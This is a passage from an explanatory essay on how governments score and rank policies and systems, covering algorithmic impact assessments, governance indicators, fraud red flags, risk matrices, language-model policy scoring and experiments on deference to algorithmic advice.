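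The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes another assessment that appears to describe the same system, since it explains the purpose of sorting claims in the same words. This assessment has a lower raw score (27) but a higher level (II). Under the published cut-offs, 27 points reach Level II only if the maximum is below about 108, so the department probably used a different version of the questionnaire. The department therefore seems to have had two sets of duties for the same software, partly because the Secretariat had changed the scale.

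### What the points add up to

Kaye writes in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the Secretariat set the points by judging how significant each question is compared with the others. Weights based on importance are misleading in a weighted sum, and a sum also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another.

Suppose a system gets every available point for impact, because its decisions do severe and permanent damage to people's rights, health and income, and no points in the other areas. Under the current maximums, it scores 52 points out of 169, or 30.8%, which is rated "moderate impact". Under the 2023 directive, that system could have made final decisions without a person. This is an extreme case, since a real system that harmful would almost certainly collect points elsewhere. But no system can reach Level IV without about 15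 points from the data questions, however much harm it does. The total depends more on how many risky features a system has than on how bad the worst one is.

Missing knowledge also lowers the score. The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the option with the fewest points when they don't know an answer. For mitigation questions this is cautious, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions it can understate the risk, because a department that knows little about a system it bought can score lower than one that investigated. The home-care official would do better to ask the company about an unknown answer than to count it as zero.

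The score is then compared with cut-offs, so a difference of a few points can change which requirements apply. The insurance system scored 30 points, three short of needing an outside review. The published ranges also leave a gap between 25% and 26%, and a current score of 43 points, or 25.4%, falls into it.

The effect grows if a comparison tool uses the levels as ratings. Suppose the tool converts Levels I to IV into 100, 67, 33 and 0, and gives governance 20% of the weight. A system with 42 risk points is in Level I and one with 44 is in Level II, so a difference of two points on the questionnaire changes the total by 6.6 points out of 100. That is more than twice the gap between the company's 71 and the neighbour's 68. An official who sees "Level II" in a column should look up the system's risk points.

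### Scoring a country's institutions

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators score whole countries by combining existing ratings from other organisations, rather than asking governments to report on themselves. The ratings come from surveys of households and firms, and from assessments by commercial risk analysts and charities. Most of them record perceptions, such as how common a business executive thinks bribery is.

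Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, set out the method. They treat each source as a noisy measurement of something nobody can observe directly, such as control of corruption. They first put the sources on a common scale, on which countries average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They then weight each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors:

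estimate = (p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + …) ÷ (1 + p₁ + p₂ + …)

standard error = 1 ÷ √(1 + p₁ + p₂ + …)

Each y is one source's rating of the country, and each p is that source's precision. The extra 1 represents the prior knowledge that most countries are near the average. It pulls the scores of countries with few sources towards 0.

An invented country has three sources, with ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 and precisions of 4, 2 and 1. The estimate is 1.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.21, and the standard error is 1 ÷ √8, or about 0.35. A 90% margin of error is 1.645 standard errors, so the country's true position probably lies between −0.37 and 0.79. If countries follow a bell curve, that range runs from about the 36th percentile to the 79th. Real countries often have more sources and therefore narrower margins.

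This is more informative than the Canadian questionnaire, which gives one number without a margin. But the formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Analysts in different organisations read the same news and each other's reports, and a scandal or an economic boom can shift all their opinions at once. If the two weaker sources in the example merely repeated the first, the margin should be ±0.74, as it would be for a single source, but the formula would still give ±0.58. Perceptions can also lag behind events, so a government that has cleaned up its tax office may keep its old reputation for years.

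The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that gives grants to poorer countries, has used these indicators to help decide which countries are eligible. Under rules it adopted in 2011, a country had to pass at least half of the 20 indicators on a scorecard. It also had to score above the median of its income group on the World Bank's measure of control of corruption. The agency's board considered other information too, so a pass didn't guarantee a grant.

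The corruption rule turned an estimate with a margin of error into a pass or a fail. A country that scores 0.1 above the median with a standard error of 0.2 passes, but there is a 31% chance that its true score is below the median, ignoring uncertainty about the median itself. A country 0.1 below the median with the same standard error fails, despite a 31% chance that its true score is above it. A country could also fail because others in its group improved, since about half the group is always below the median.

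The agency had a reason to accept such errors, because a rule announced in advance makes it harder to reward an ally with poor institutions. The indicators are much less useful to the home-care official because they describe a country, not the supplier she is considering.

### Red flags in contracts and payments

Analysts can score contracts on what officials and firms did instead of what people think of them. In *Uncovering High-Level Corruption*, Fazekas and Kocsis (2020) used official data on 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries. They defined corruption as the unjustified restriction of access to contracts in order to favour one bidder. They looked for signs of this, such as a single bid in a market where several firms compete, no published call for tenders, or a very short time to submit bids, and combined these red flags into one score for each contract.

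In a simplified version with six flags of equal weight, a contract with one bidder, no published call and a closed procedure scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5. Each flag can have an innocent explanation. A small town may get one bid for snow clearance because only one firm nearby owns a plough. The score therefore measures how closely a contract resembles a rigged one, not the probability that someone rigged it.

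Fazekas and Kocsis found that their scores, averaged by country, were consistent with established national indicators, and they also tested the scores on individual contracts. The national comparison gives limited reassurance because many of the established indicators rely on perceptions. It also can't show whether a particular high-scoring contract is corrupt.

Arachne, the Commission's tool, works on the same principle. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how often Arachne's alerts prove correct, which is what an agency receiving one most needs to know.

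Because fraud is rare, even a good tool produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A tool flags 80 of these, along with 5% of the 9,900 honest payments, which is 495. Only 14% of the 575 alerts are correct. Inspectors who treat an alert as close to proof will wrongly suspect about six honest recipients for every fraud the tool catches. Others may start to dismiss alerts after seeing several false ones in a row.

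The same tool misses 20 frauds. If inspectors open only the flagged files, nobody finds these 20, and the tool appears in the agency's records to have caught every fraud. To estimate the number missed, the agency has to check a random sample of unflagged payments. The Canadian insurance programme planned a similar check of claims that its model labelled as unchanged.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026), who heads the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit that works on public spending, argues that fraud examiners in US federal agencies may rely too much on a risk score or favour fraud patterns they already know. He says agencies should test how people use these tools as well as whether the model is accurate. This fits the arithmetic, because the 14% depends on the tool and the payments, while the harm depends on what an inspector does with each alert.

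### Multiplying ratings that aren't quantities

Many organisations score risks with a matrix. Someone rates how likely a problem is from 1 to 5, rates how severe it would be from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two. The product determines whether the cell is green, amber or red.

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them, so multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order. For example, suppose the likelihood bands are 20 percentage points wide and the severity bands are €20,000 wide, both starting at zero.

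| Problem | Likelihood | Cost | Ratings | Product | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost access logs | 39% | €39,000 | 2 and 2 | 4 | €15,210 |
| Faulty printed forms | 85% | €5,000 | 5 and 1 | 5 | €4,250 |

The matrix ranks the forms above the lost logs, although the lost logs would cost 3.6 times as much on average. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them gives the same order, since 5 + 1 is also more than 2 + 2. The bands give 39% and 21% the same likelihood rating, and €5,000 and €19,000 the same cost rating, so most of the information is lost before anyone multiplies the ratings.

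Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also found that when frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Governance failures often follow this pattern, with many small clerical errors and an occasional disaster.

A risk matrix is a reasonable way to sort obvious cases in a meeting, such as telling a 5-by-5 risk from a 1-by-1 risk, and a group may learn something by arguing about where to place a problem. This doesn't justify giving money or inspectors to everything that scores 12 and nothing to what scores 10, since even a defender of the matrix can say it was never meant to separate close cases.

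Cox's criticism applies less directly to the Canadian questionnaire, which doesn't multiply likelihood by severity. But its points are also ordinal. "Reversible" earns 1 point and "several data sources" earns 4, and nobody has measured whether the second is four times as risky. Asking people to estimate likelihood and cost directly, as ranges if necessary, avoids this problem, but they usually can't estimate both for harms such as damage to someone's dignity.

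### Who fills in the form

The department that wants to use the system answers the Canadian questions. It knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in a low level. The Secretariat's team can help, but Kaye reports that departments don't have to work with it. Benoit Deshaies, the Secretariat's director of responsible data and AI, told her that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality, and that early ones often came from IT staff who might lack the background to judge legal or social effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that people consulted for the review of the directive asked for better assessments and stronger oversight.

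The form also makes it easy to aim for a level. The online version that the insurance programme used, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score, and users can repeat the questionnaire as often as they like. The government doesn't store the answers, so it would not notice if a department completed five drafts at Level II before a final version at Level I. This isn't evidence that departments game the score, and a team may have a legitimate reason to repeat the questionnaire, such as seeing how redesigning a risky system changes the result.

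Outside review is the main check on these answers. When Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built a model to streamline work permit applications, data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry reviewed it. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* lists validating the department's own assessment among the review's goals. But the 2023 directive requires a review only from Level II upwards, so a department that understates its risks enough to reach Level I no longer needs the review that might have caught the error. An office could narrow this gap by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers.

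Scores that outsiders calculate can also be manipulated. A corrupt buyer who knows that a single bid raises a flag can arrange a second, token bid from a friendly firm. Staff inside the scoring organisation can distort scores too. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, a separate ranking of countries by their business rules, after investigators reported that staff had changed data in ways that improved China's rank.

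### The case for a crude score

Defenders of these scores can accept most of this and still ask what would replace them. Without the questionnaire, somebody in the employment department would probably have decided that sorting old claims was low-risk, and might have written nothing down. The department had to publish its answers and the points for each, so anyone can see that the risk level depended on a doubtful "no" about explaining the algorithm. Outsiders can therefore dispute that answer, which they couldn't do if they didn't know about the judgment.

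Kaye describes how William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, uses the published record. IRCC's assessments are his main public source about the software that affects his clients. He has criticised the process, but a supporting analysis that IRCC published with one assessment helped him and his colleagues learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the software categorised applicants. They had earlier asked for such analyses with little success.

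The supporting analysis was the useful document in that case, because Tao would have learned very little from "Level II" alone. The defence is therefore strongest when an office publishes the answers and reasons along with the score, and when people outside it, such as immigration lawyers, have the time and motive to read them. Fraud alerts usually stay inside the agency, so a firm that scores badly may never learn that it has a score to contest. A "low" in the ministry's governance column, with no form attached, is no easier to challenge than an unrecorded opinion, though it looks more like a measurement.

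## Can language models compare and score policies reliably?

The home-care official could skip the forms and workshops, paste the four proposals into a chatbot and ask it to rate each from 0 to 100. Within a minute she would have a table with a sentence of justification in every cell. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. They will give a number for almost any criterion, but it is much harder to find out whether that number measures anything.

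In 2026, researchers at Harvard built software that scores AI laws and proposals on several policy goals, while the OECD built a toolkit that finds policies for officials to read but does not score them. Both deal with whole policies, unlike most research on decision-support tools.

### How the Harvard instrument scores a law

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score texts on five goals, which they call attributes: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Each attribute has a rubric of six or seven weighted variables with written definitions, 31 in total. The team interviewed 24 experts and compiled a list of 91 "model policies", including the Sherman Act (the US antitrust statute of 1890) and the EU's AI Act. The list is grouped by attribute, and three laws appear under two attributes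 each.

To score a policy, the software cuts the text into chunks of 200 words, each sharing 50 words with the one before. An embedding model, a relative of the models behind chatbots, converts every chunk into a long list of numbers, and does the same with the definition of each variable. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

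similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

For each variable, the software keeps only the highest similarity that any chunk reaches, so that a short but relevant passage doesn't vanish in the average of a long law. An attribute's score is the weighted sum of these maximums, multiplied by 100. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, gets its antitrust score like this:

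| Antitrust variable | Weight | Highest similarity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | 30% | 50.90 | 15.27 |
| Merger scrutiny | 20% | 46.04 | 9.21 |
| Enforcement capacity | 20% | 46.76 | 9.35 |
| Interoperability and open standards | 15% | 56.29 | 8.44 |
| Data access | 10% | 54.04 | 5.40 |
| Exclusionary conduct | 5% | 52.55 | 2.63 |
| Antitrust score | | | 50.31 |

The team publishes its weights and invites users to change them, but they have little effect on this score. A weighted average always falls within the range of its inputs, so any set of weights would give a score between 46.04 and 56.29.

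### Topics and effects

A high similarity means that some passage is roughly about what the definition describes. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. If the company's contract for the home-care system contained the sentence "the supplier has no duty to keep access logs", the chunk containing it would probably score well on a criterion about keeping access logs. A section of the US government's AI Action Plan titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" gets its highest score for antitrust.

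All 455 scores (91 policies on five attributes) also fall in a narrow range, between 29.16 and 67.45. Carvão and colleagues take this as evidence that AI policies pursue several goals at once, though they concede that embedding models tend to compress similarities into a narrow range.

Their published scores suggest that compression explains much of it. The Sherman Act scores 41.15 on antitrust and 40.71 on national security, but Congress in 1890 is unlikely to have cared about both almost equally. US export rules for computer chips score lower on national security (34.21) than on antitrust (35.82). The Colorado AI Act, whose strongest matches are with consumer protection and bias, scores 53.83 on antitrust, higher than eight of the ten policies the team filed under antitrust.

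Two features of the method could produce such results. Many of the definitions mention AI, so any law about AI partly matches them, whatever its purpose. A longer text also has more chunks, and so more chances of a high maximum score. Scoring a few irrelevant texts, such as a cookery book, would show the baseline score for unrelated text. If the cookery book scored about 35, the Digital Markets Act's scores of 50 on antitrust and 39 on industrial policy would be 15 and 4 points above the baseline, which is a much sharper contrast.

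The method has particular trouble with safety. According to the paper, the 20 policies filed under safety score 54.7 on average for national security and 53.3 for safety. (Averaging the published scores gives 54.6 and 52.7, a slightly wider gap.) Some of this overlap is real, because both rubrics cover cybersecurity and many safety policies deal with attacks on power grids or hospitals. But an official who used the method to find safety laws would often get the wrong answer. Carvão and colleagues report that 73 of the 91 policies score highest on the attribute the team filed them under. A count of the published scores gives 69, which includes 60 of the 71 policies outside safety but only 9 of the 20 safety policies.

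Random guessing would match about one in five, so the scores contain information. But the test was lenient because the team had used the same 91 policies to develop the rubrics.

The three laws that the team listed twice have two different sets of scores. The largest gap is for California's SB 53 of 2025, which appears under both industrial policy and safety. It scores 43.87 on safety in one entry and 55.28 in the other, and in each entry its top attribute is the one it is listed under. The two entries may use different parts of the law, but Carvão and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is larger than the spread of the Digital Markets Act's five scores. Three different documents also have identical similarities, to two decimal places, on all six national security variables, and these values fit the published total for only one of the three. This looks like a copying error.

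### Six commercial models on the same laws

Carvão and colleagues also gave five of the policies to six commercial language models, with a prompt that imitates how an analyst might use a chatbot. The prompt contained the definitions and asked for a rating of each variable, from 0 for "not addressed", through 25 for a weak or symbolic mention, to 100 for a central focus with enforceable mandates. These are the totals for the Digital Markets Act, rounded to one decimal place, with the attributes in the order in which the Harvard method ranks them:

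| Model | Antitrust | Civil and human rights | Safety and security | National security | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's embedding method | 50.3 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 53.8 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
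| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.8 | 45.0 | 11.3 | 0 | 2.5 |

The table doesn't support the team's interpretation that its own method captures the Act's secondary provisions on interoperability, data access and market structure while the commercial models "see only the headline category". All six models give the Act between 29 and 60 points for civil and human rights, which isn't the main subject of a competition law. Interoperability, data access and market concentration are all variables in the antitrust rubric, so a score of 100 for antitrust already includes full credit for them.

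The low industrial policy scores also look reasonable. That rubric covers job training, research funding, factories, computing capacity, energy and national competitiveness, and a law about the conduct of online platforms has little to do with most of them. The prompt includes an instruction to give 0 to anything the law doesn't address, whereas the embedding method gave every policy at least 29 on every rubric.

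The team makes a similar claim about the AI provisions of the 2026 US defence authorisation act. It argues that DeepSeek's model reduced them to a single dimension by scoring them 38.75 for national security and zero for antitrust and civil rights. The same model also scored them 33.75 for safety and 10 for industrial policy.

The embedding scores measure whether a topic is present, while the prompt-based scores are meant to measure how strong and enforceable the provisions are. The models also received at most 35,000 characters of each text, roughly 5,500 words, so they may have rated only the opening of a long law.

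The Harvard method and the commercial models agree more than the argument between the two sides implies. For each of the five policies, the Harvard method and all six models rank the same attribute first. On the Digital Markets Act, three of the models rank all five attributes in the same order as the Harvard method.

The models disagree about score levels. For the defence provisions, the national security score ranges from 38.75 (DeepSeek) to 71.25 (Gemini). On each of the five policies, the commercial models' highest and lowest scores for the main attribute differ by 20 to 32.5 points. If an office rated two proposals with one model and two with another, the ranking could mostly reflect which model rated which proposal.

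No panel of lawyers or policy analysts scored the same laws, so neither side's scores can be treated as correct and used to check the other's. The experts helped to choose the policies and revise the rubrics, but they found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise. The team also ran a larger test, in which its method, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 each sorted 883 US government documents by main attribute. The totals were broadly similar, except for the division between safety and national security. But the totals could be similar even if the three disagreed about individual documents. The team spot-checked its method against the database's own labels but does not report how often they agreed.

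Carvão and colleagues recommend a method like theirs for formal scoring, because anyone can inspect and rerun it. They don't claim it is better in general, and they recommend commercial models for exploration. The public prototype uses commercial models to produce its scores, so officials who try it can't inspect and rerun the scoring in the same way.

### The OECD's decision not to score

The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes a tool for governments that want to find gaps in their AI policies. A ministry answers questions about six areas, including data governance and computing capacity, and then receives examples of other countries' policies on the points it wants to work on.

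The OECD left numeric scales out of the questionnaire because it considered numbers hard to interpret here and thought they would suggest a ranking. Users choose between "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes/Implemented". Participants in its Latin American and Caribbean workshop had asked for a tool that guides governments without evaluating them. One drawback is that a ministry with no oversight body gives the same answer as one that doesn't know whether it has one.

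The toolkit's chatbot answers questions about one document at a time. It shows each answer beside the source page, with a box around the supporting passage. The OECD chose this over summaries of several documents, which it says can obscure context and are harder to verify. Most of the 14 officials and development agency staff it interviewed also preferred separate summaries, though a minority wanted a single consolidated answer. Interviewees said unacceptable errors would include wrong legal information, invented citations and outdated data. Readers can easily spot an invented citation by checking the boxed passage, but they can't tell from it whether the government has since repealed the law.

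The toolkit also uses embeddings and cosine similarity, but only to search for documents that may be relevant. The OECD doesn't publish its similarity cut-off because people easily misread such scores as "percent relevant". The Harvard team's scores out of 100 are easy to misread in the same way.

Even without grades, the software influences what officials see. For each policy priority and region, the toolkit considers up to 50 documents. Three language models then classify each one as relevant or not. If at least two classify it as relevant with enough confidence, the toolkit accepts it without human review. If none does, the toolkit drops it. OECD analysts review the cases in between. The toolkit then sorts the examples by relevance, region, date and other factors, and shows officials up to ten worldwide or three from their region.

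If all three models reject a useful policy, no analyst or official sees it, which can lead to an omission error. The OECD hasn't yet calibrated the models against human labels. It plans to do so using cases where its analysts overrule the models, but analysts see only the flagged documents. Mistakes the models make confidently will stay hidden unless somebody also checks a random sample of the unflagged documents, as with unflagged payments.

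The first version of the questionnaire also leaves out any policy priority for which the OECD's collection has no relevant example. The OECD publishes a list of these gaps, but a ministry that relies on the questionnaire alone won't be asked about those priorities. Governments submit the examples voluntarily, and the OECD doesn't check whether the policies worked. The OECD also released the pilot without formally testing the whole system with users. Its documentation lists measures of accuracy, such as how faithful the answers are to the source, but gives no results.

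### Does the same question get the same score?

A rating is of little use if it changes when someone asks again. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) measured this for language models' ratings of how well 31 jurisdictions are prepared for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. The models scored six categories, such as policy and research, from detailed rubrics, and reviewers then corrected the scores. The subject is unusual, but many governance indices similarly rate a country's institutions from a rubric.

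Rost ran the scoring at least three times for 15 jurisdictions. Repeated scores for the same jurisdiction had an average standard deviation of 4.39 points out of 100. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 puts it 19th, but a score of 50.3 would have put it first, ahead of the United Kingdom's 49.

The United Kingdom leads the second-placed European Union by 2.25 points. If the published scores are the true averages and a new run varies by the typical amount, the European Union would come out ahead about 36% of the time. Rost therefore advises readers to rely on broad tiers instead of exact ranks. Even the tiers aren't reliable for every country, since the Netherlands scores above the tier boundary of 40 in some runs and below it in others.

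Sensitivity analysis of the weights wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the instability was in the ratings. Rost changed the weights in several ways and the ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation above 0.99 for moderate changes. Reviewers may have corrected some of the instability, but no independent raters scored the countries blind, so there is no way to tell how close the final numbers are to what experts would have given.

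The wording of the instructions can also matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested language models that read a record of what an AI agent did, compare it with a written safety policy, and label it safe or unsafe. The models judge single cases, so applying the results to ratings of policies is an inference, but the task resembles reading a document and applying a rubric.

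Weng and colleagues first repeated identical prompts to see how often a verdict changed by chance. They then rewrote the safety policy without changing its meaning, and three people checked the rewrites on points such as scope, exceptions and burden of proof. In the main experiment, they used four small, inexpensive models and subtracted the chance changes from the results.

| Model | Verdicts that change on an identical repeat | Extra changes from rewording | Extra changes from moving the exceptions |
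|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The third column averages three kinds of rewording, including the one in the last column. Moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front was the most disruptive for three of the four small models, even though the exceptions' meaning stayed the same. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small models' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

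GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, gave the most encouraging result. Rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning it with identical wording. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 59% of its verdicts changed, all from unsafe to safe, so it was responding to what the policy required. They still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases under policies with the same meaning. But if rewording has no extra effect, those changes are probably the same random variation seen in identical reruns, and taking the majority verdict from several runs should reduce them.

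The small models also disagreed with each other. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on between 63% and 88% of identical cases, and the cases where a model changed its verdict were mostly different for each model. Even a model that gives a case the same score every time can be wrong.

### What a model can do for an official now

The case for having models find and extract text is stronger than the case for having them score it, partly because they have recalled policy poorly from memory. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 about 21,000 questions on Chinese and US policy. The models correctly answered 42% to 62% of the questions that asked them to recall facts, such as the date of a policy or the content of an article, and 66% to 80% of those that asked them to apply a policy, for example by calculating a payment. Newer models probably know more,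 but an official doesn't need to rely on a model's memory if she gives it the document, as in the OECD's one-document design.

The home-care official could ask a model to search every file for passages about access logs and give the page for each. That search would probably turn up the auditor's letter. She can check a quoted passage in seconds, so a wrong one does little harm. It is harder to check whether the model missed a passage. It would help to pick a few facts she already knows are in the files and see whether the model finds them.

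Using a model to draft ratings is also reasonable if each rating comes with the passage it rests on. A draft of "40 for record-keeping, see page 12 of the auditor's letter" gives the official evidence to check and dispute, which 40 alone doesn't. The same model should rate every option with the same rubric, and the office should run it several times and show the spread. If the company's system gets 71, 64 and 75 on three runs and the neighbour's gets 68, 70 and 66, the ratings are no reason to prefer either. The office should also repeat the runs with the rubric's exceptions in a different place, since this takes little effort and several models did poorly on it. Passing these checks would show that the ratings are stable, which is necessary, but stable ratings can still be wrong.

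That requires people to rate some of the same options without seeing the model's scores. Two or three officials could each rate a sample of past proposals and compare their ratings with one another before comparing them with the model's. If the officials differ by 20 points among themselves, a model within 20 points of their average is doing about as well as they are, and the criterion probably needs a clearer definition. The Harvard team could run this test on its five benchmark laws with a handful of lawyers, and would learn more from it than from adding a seventh commercial model.

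People should set the weights and do some of the ratings themselves, even if a model passes. For example, whether "should maintain records" binds a supplier depends on the rest of the contract and its governing law. Several of the experts in the Harvard interviews warned that a law's effects depend on more than its text, including funding, enforcement and how officials carry it out over several years. A model that reads only the text can't rate these factors, though it will still produce a number if asked.

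## Do people in experiments defer to a machine's recommendation?

The effect of a ranking depends on what the official does with it, whether it comes from a weighted sum, a questionnaire or a chatbot. Researchers have tested how people respond to recommendations by giving them a task, a doubtful or wrong recommendation, and some evidence against it. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers ask three different questions and often report all the answers as automation bias.

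### Three questions and their measures

Some researchers test whether people follow a machine more than a human adviser by giving two groups the same advice. They tell one group that software produced it and the other that an expert did, then compare how many people in each group follow it.

Other experiments test whether wrong advice causes mistakes that people would have avoided unaided. This requires either a group that gets no advice or a record of each person's answer before the advice, so that researchers can measure how much the error rate rises.

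Researchers can also test whether a person using the tool decides better than either the person or the tool alone. To do this, they need to measure the accuracy of all three across a mix of cases, including many where the tool is right.

The same results can show that a machine's wrong advice misleads people, that it misleads them no more than a person's wrong advice, and that correct advice helps them. Suppose officials judge whether applicants qualify for an allowance, and 10 in 100 judge wrongly without advice. After wrong advice, 30 in 100 do, whether the advice comes from software or a consultant. After correct advice, 5 in 100 do.

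These officials follow software and consultants equally, so they show no extra deference to machines. But wrong advice triples their error rate. They are right in 90% of files without advice, 95% with correct advice and 70% with wrong advice. Whether the tool helps overall depends on how often it is right. If it is right in 90% of files, officials who use it are right in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5% of files, which is better than the 90% for officials or the tool alone. If it is right in only 70% of files, officials who use it are right in 87.5%, so they would do better without it.

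When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that she covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the official thinks an in-house system would take 24 months to build, the tool gives 12 months, and she settles on 21. She moved 3 of a possible 12 months toward the tool's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

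An average weight can mislead. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone met the tool halfway, or that half the group copied it and the other half ignored it. It also doesn't show whether people relied on the tool too much. If her errors and the tool's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is:

best weight = (her typical error)² ÷ ((her typical error)² + (the tool's typical error)²)

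If she is typically wrong by 8 months and the tool by 4, the best weight to give the tool's estimate is 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8, so her 0.25 was far too low. If she is typically wrong by 4 months and the tool by 8, the best weight is 0.2, so her 0.25 was slightly too high.

A measure based on the distance between answers doesn't work for a choice between options, such as building a system or buying one, because there is no distance between them. Experiments on choices instead count how many people pick what the adviser recommended.

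### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

Much of the worry about automation bias goes back to a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). As in Skitka's report to NASA, students tracked a moving target while checking gauges that were always right, and some also had a fallible computer aid that told them when an event needed a response.

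Students who had an aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

The omission errors are good evidence that the aid caused mistakes, because the unaided group faced the same events. The experiment can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a person, since nobody got the same prompts from a human co-pilot. The students were also new to the task and the aid, and had no professional training.

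As in the ministry, the contrary evidence was available, but the students had to look for it. They could settle whether the aid was right by reading a gauge, though, while the auditor's letter only gives the official a reason to doubt the company.

### Dismissing a teacher

Experiments with public decisions came much later. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to decide which one of three teachers' trial contracts the school would not renew. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants.

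Participants saw a table with a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's performance. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

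The three scores were 8, 6 and 4. The researchers never gave the 4 to the teacher with the negative evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the written evidence. The table shows how many followed the score by dismissing the teacher with the 4.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
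| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In each group, 77% to 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation instead. The two groups of citizens showed no extra deference to the algorithm. Combined, 11.1% of them followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. Given the margin of error, the true figure for the algorithm could be roughly 8% to 15%, so a small difference in either direction is possible but a large one is not. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and chance would not easily explain the difference.

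### What a difference of zero means

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no extra deference to algorithms, but this does not show that people resist wrong advice. If 60% of the citizens had followed the algorithm and 60% the consultants, the difference would have been zero, and both advisers would have misled most of the people they advised. The study used consultants as the comparison because earlier experiments couldn't show whether people were responding to the algorithm itself or to any expert advice that included a number. That is a good reason, but the design has no group that saw the evaluations without a score.

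The low percentages are more informative than the difference. Even if nobody would have dismissed the teacher with the 4 unaided, the score misled at most about one citizen in nine. The true figure is probably lower, since between 6% and 11% of participants dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some participants may have chosen carelessly or for private reasons.

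It is less clear that the participants were right. Nothing in the task showed that the score was wrong, and the researchers had told everyone that it was 95% accurate. Someone who believed that claim had a good reason to prefer the score to a few remarks by one personnel officer. The majority's choice could reflect sound judgement or excessive distrust of scores, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

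The task also made the score easy to resist. A plainly worded evaluation appeared next to it, and participants had only three teachers to compare and no other tasks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the results may also differ from those in aviation because users there have long experience of reliable automation. Only 21% of the citizens who saw the algorithm's score said they knew of public bodies using algorithms. The researchers expect that officials may defer more after working with accurate systems for some time.

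### When the advice fits a stereotype

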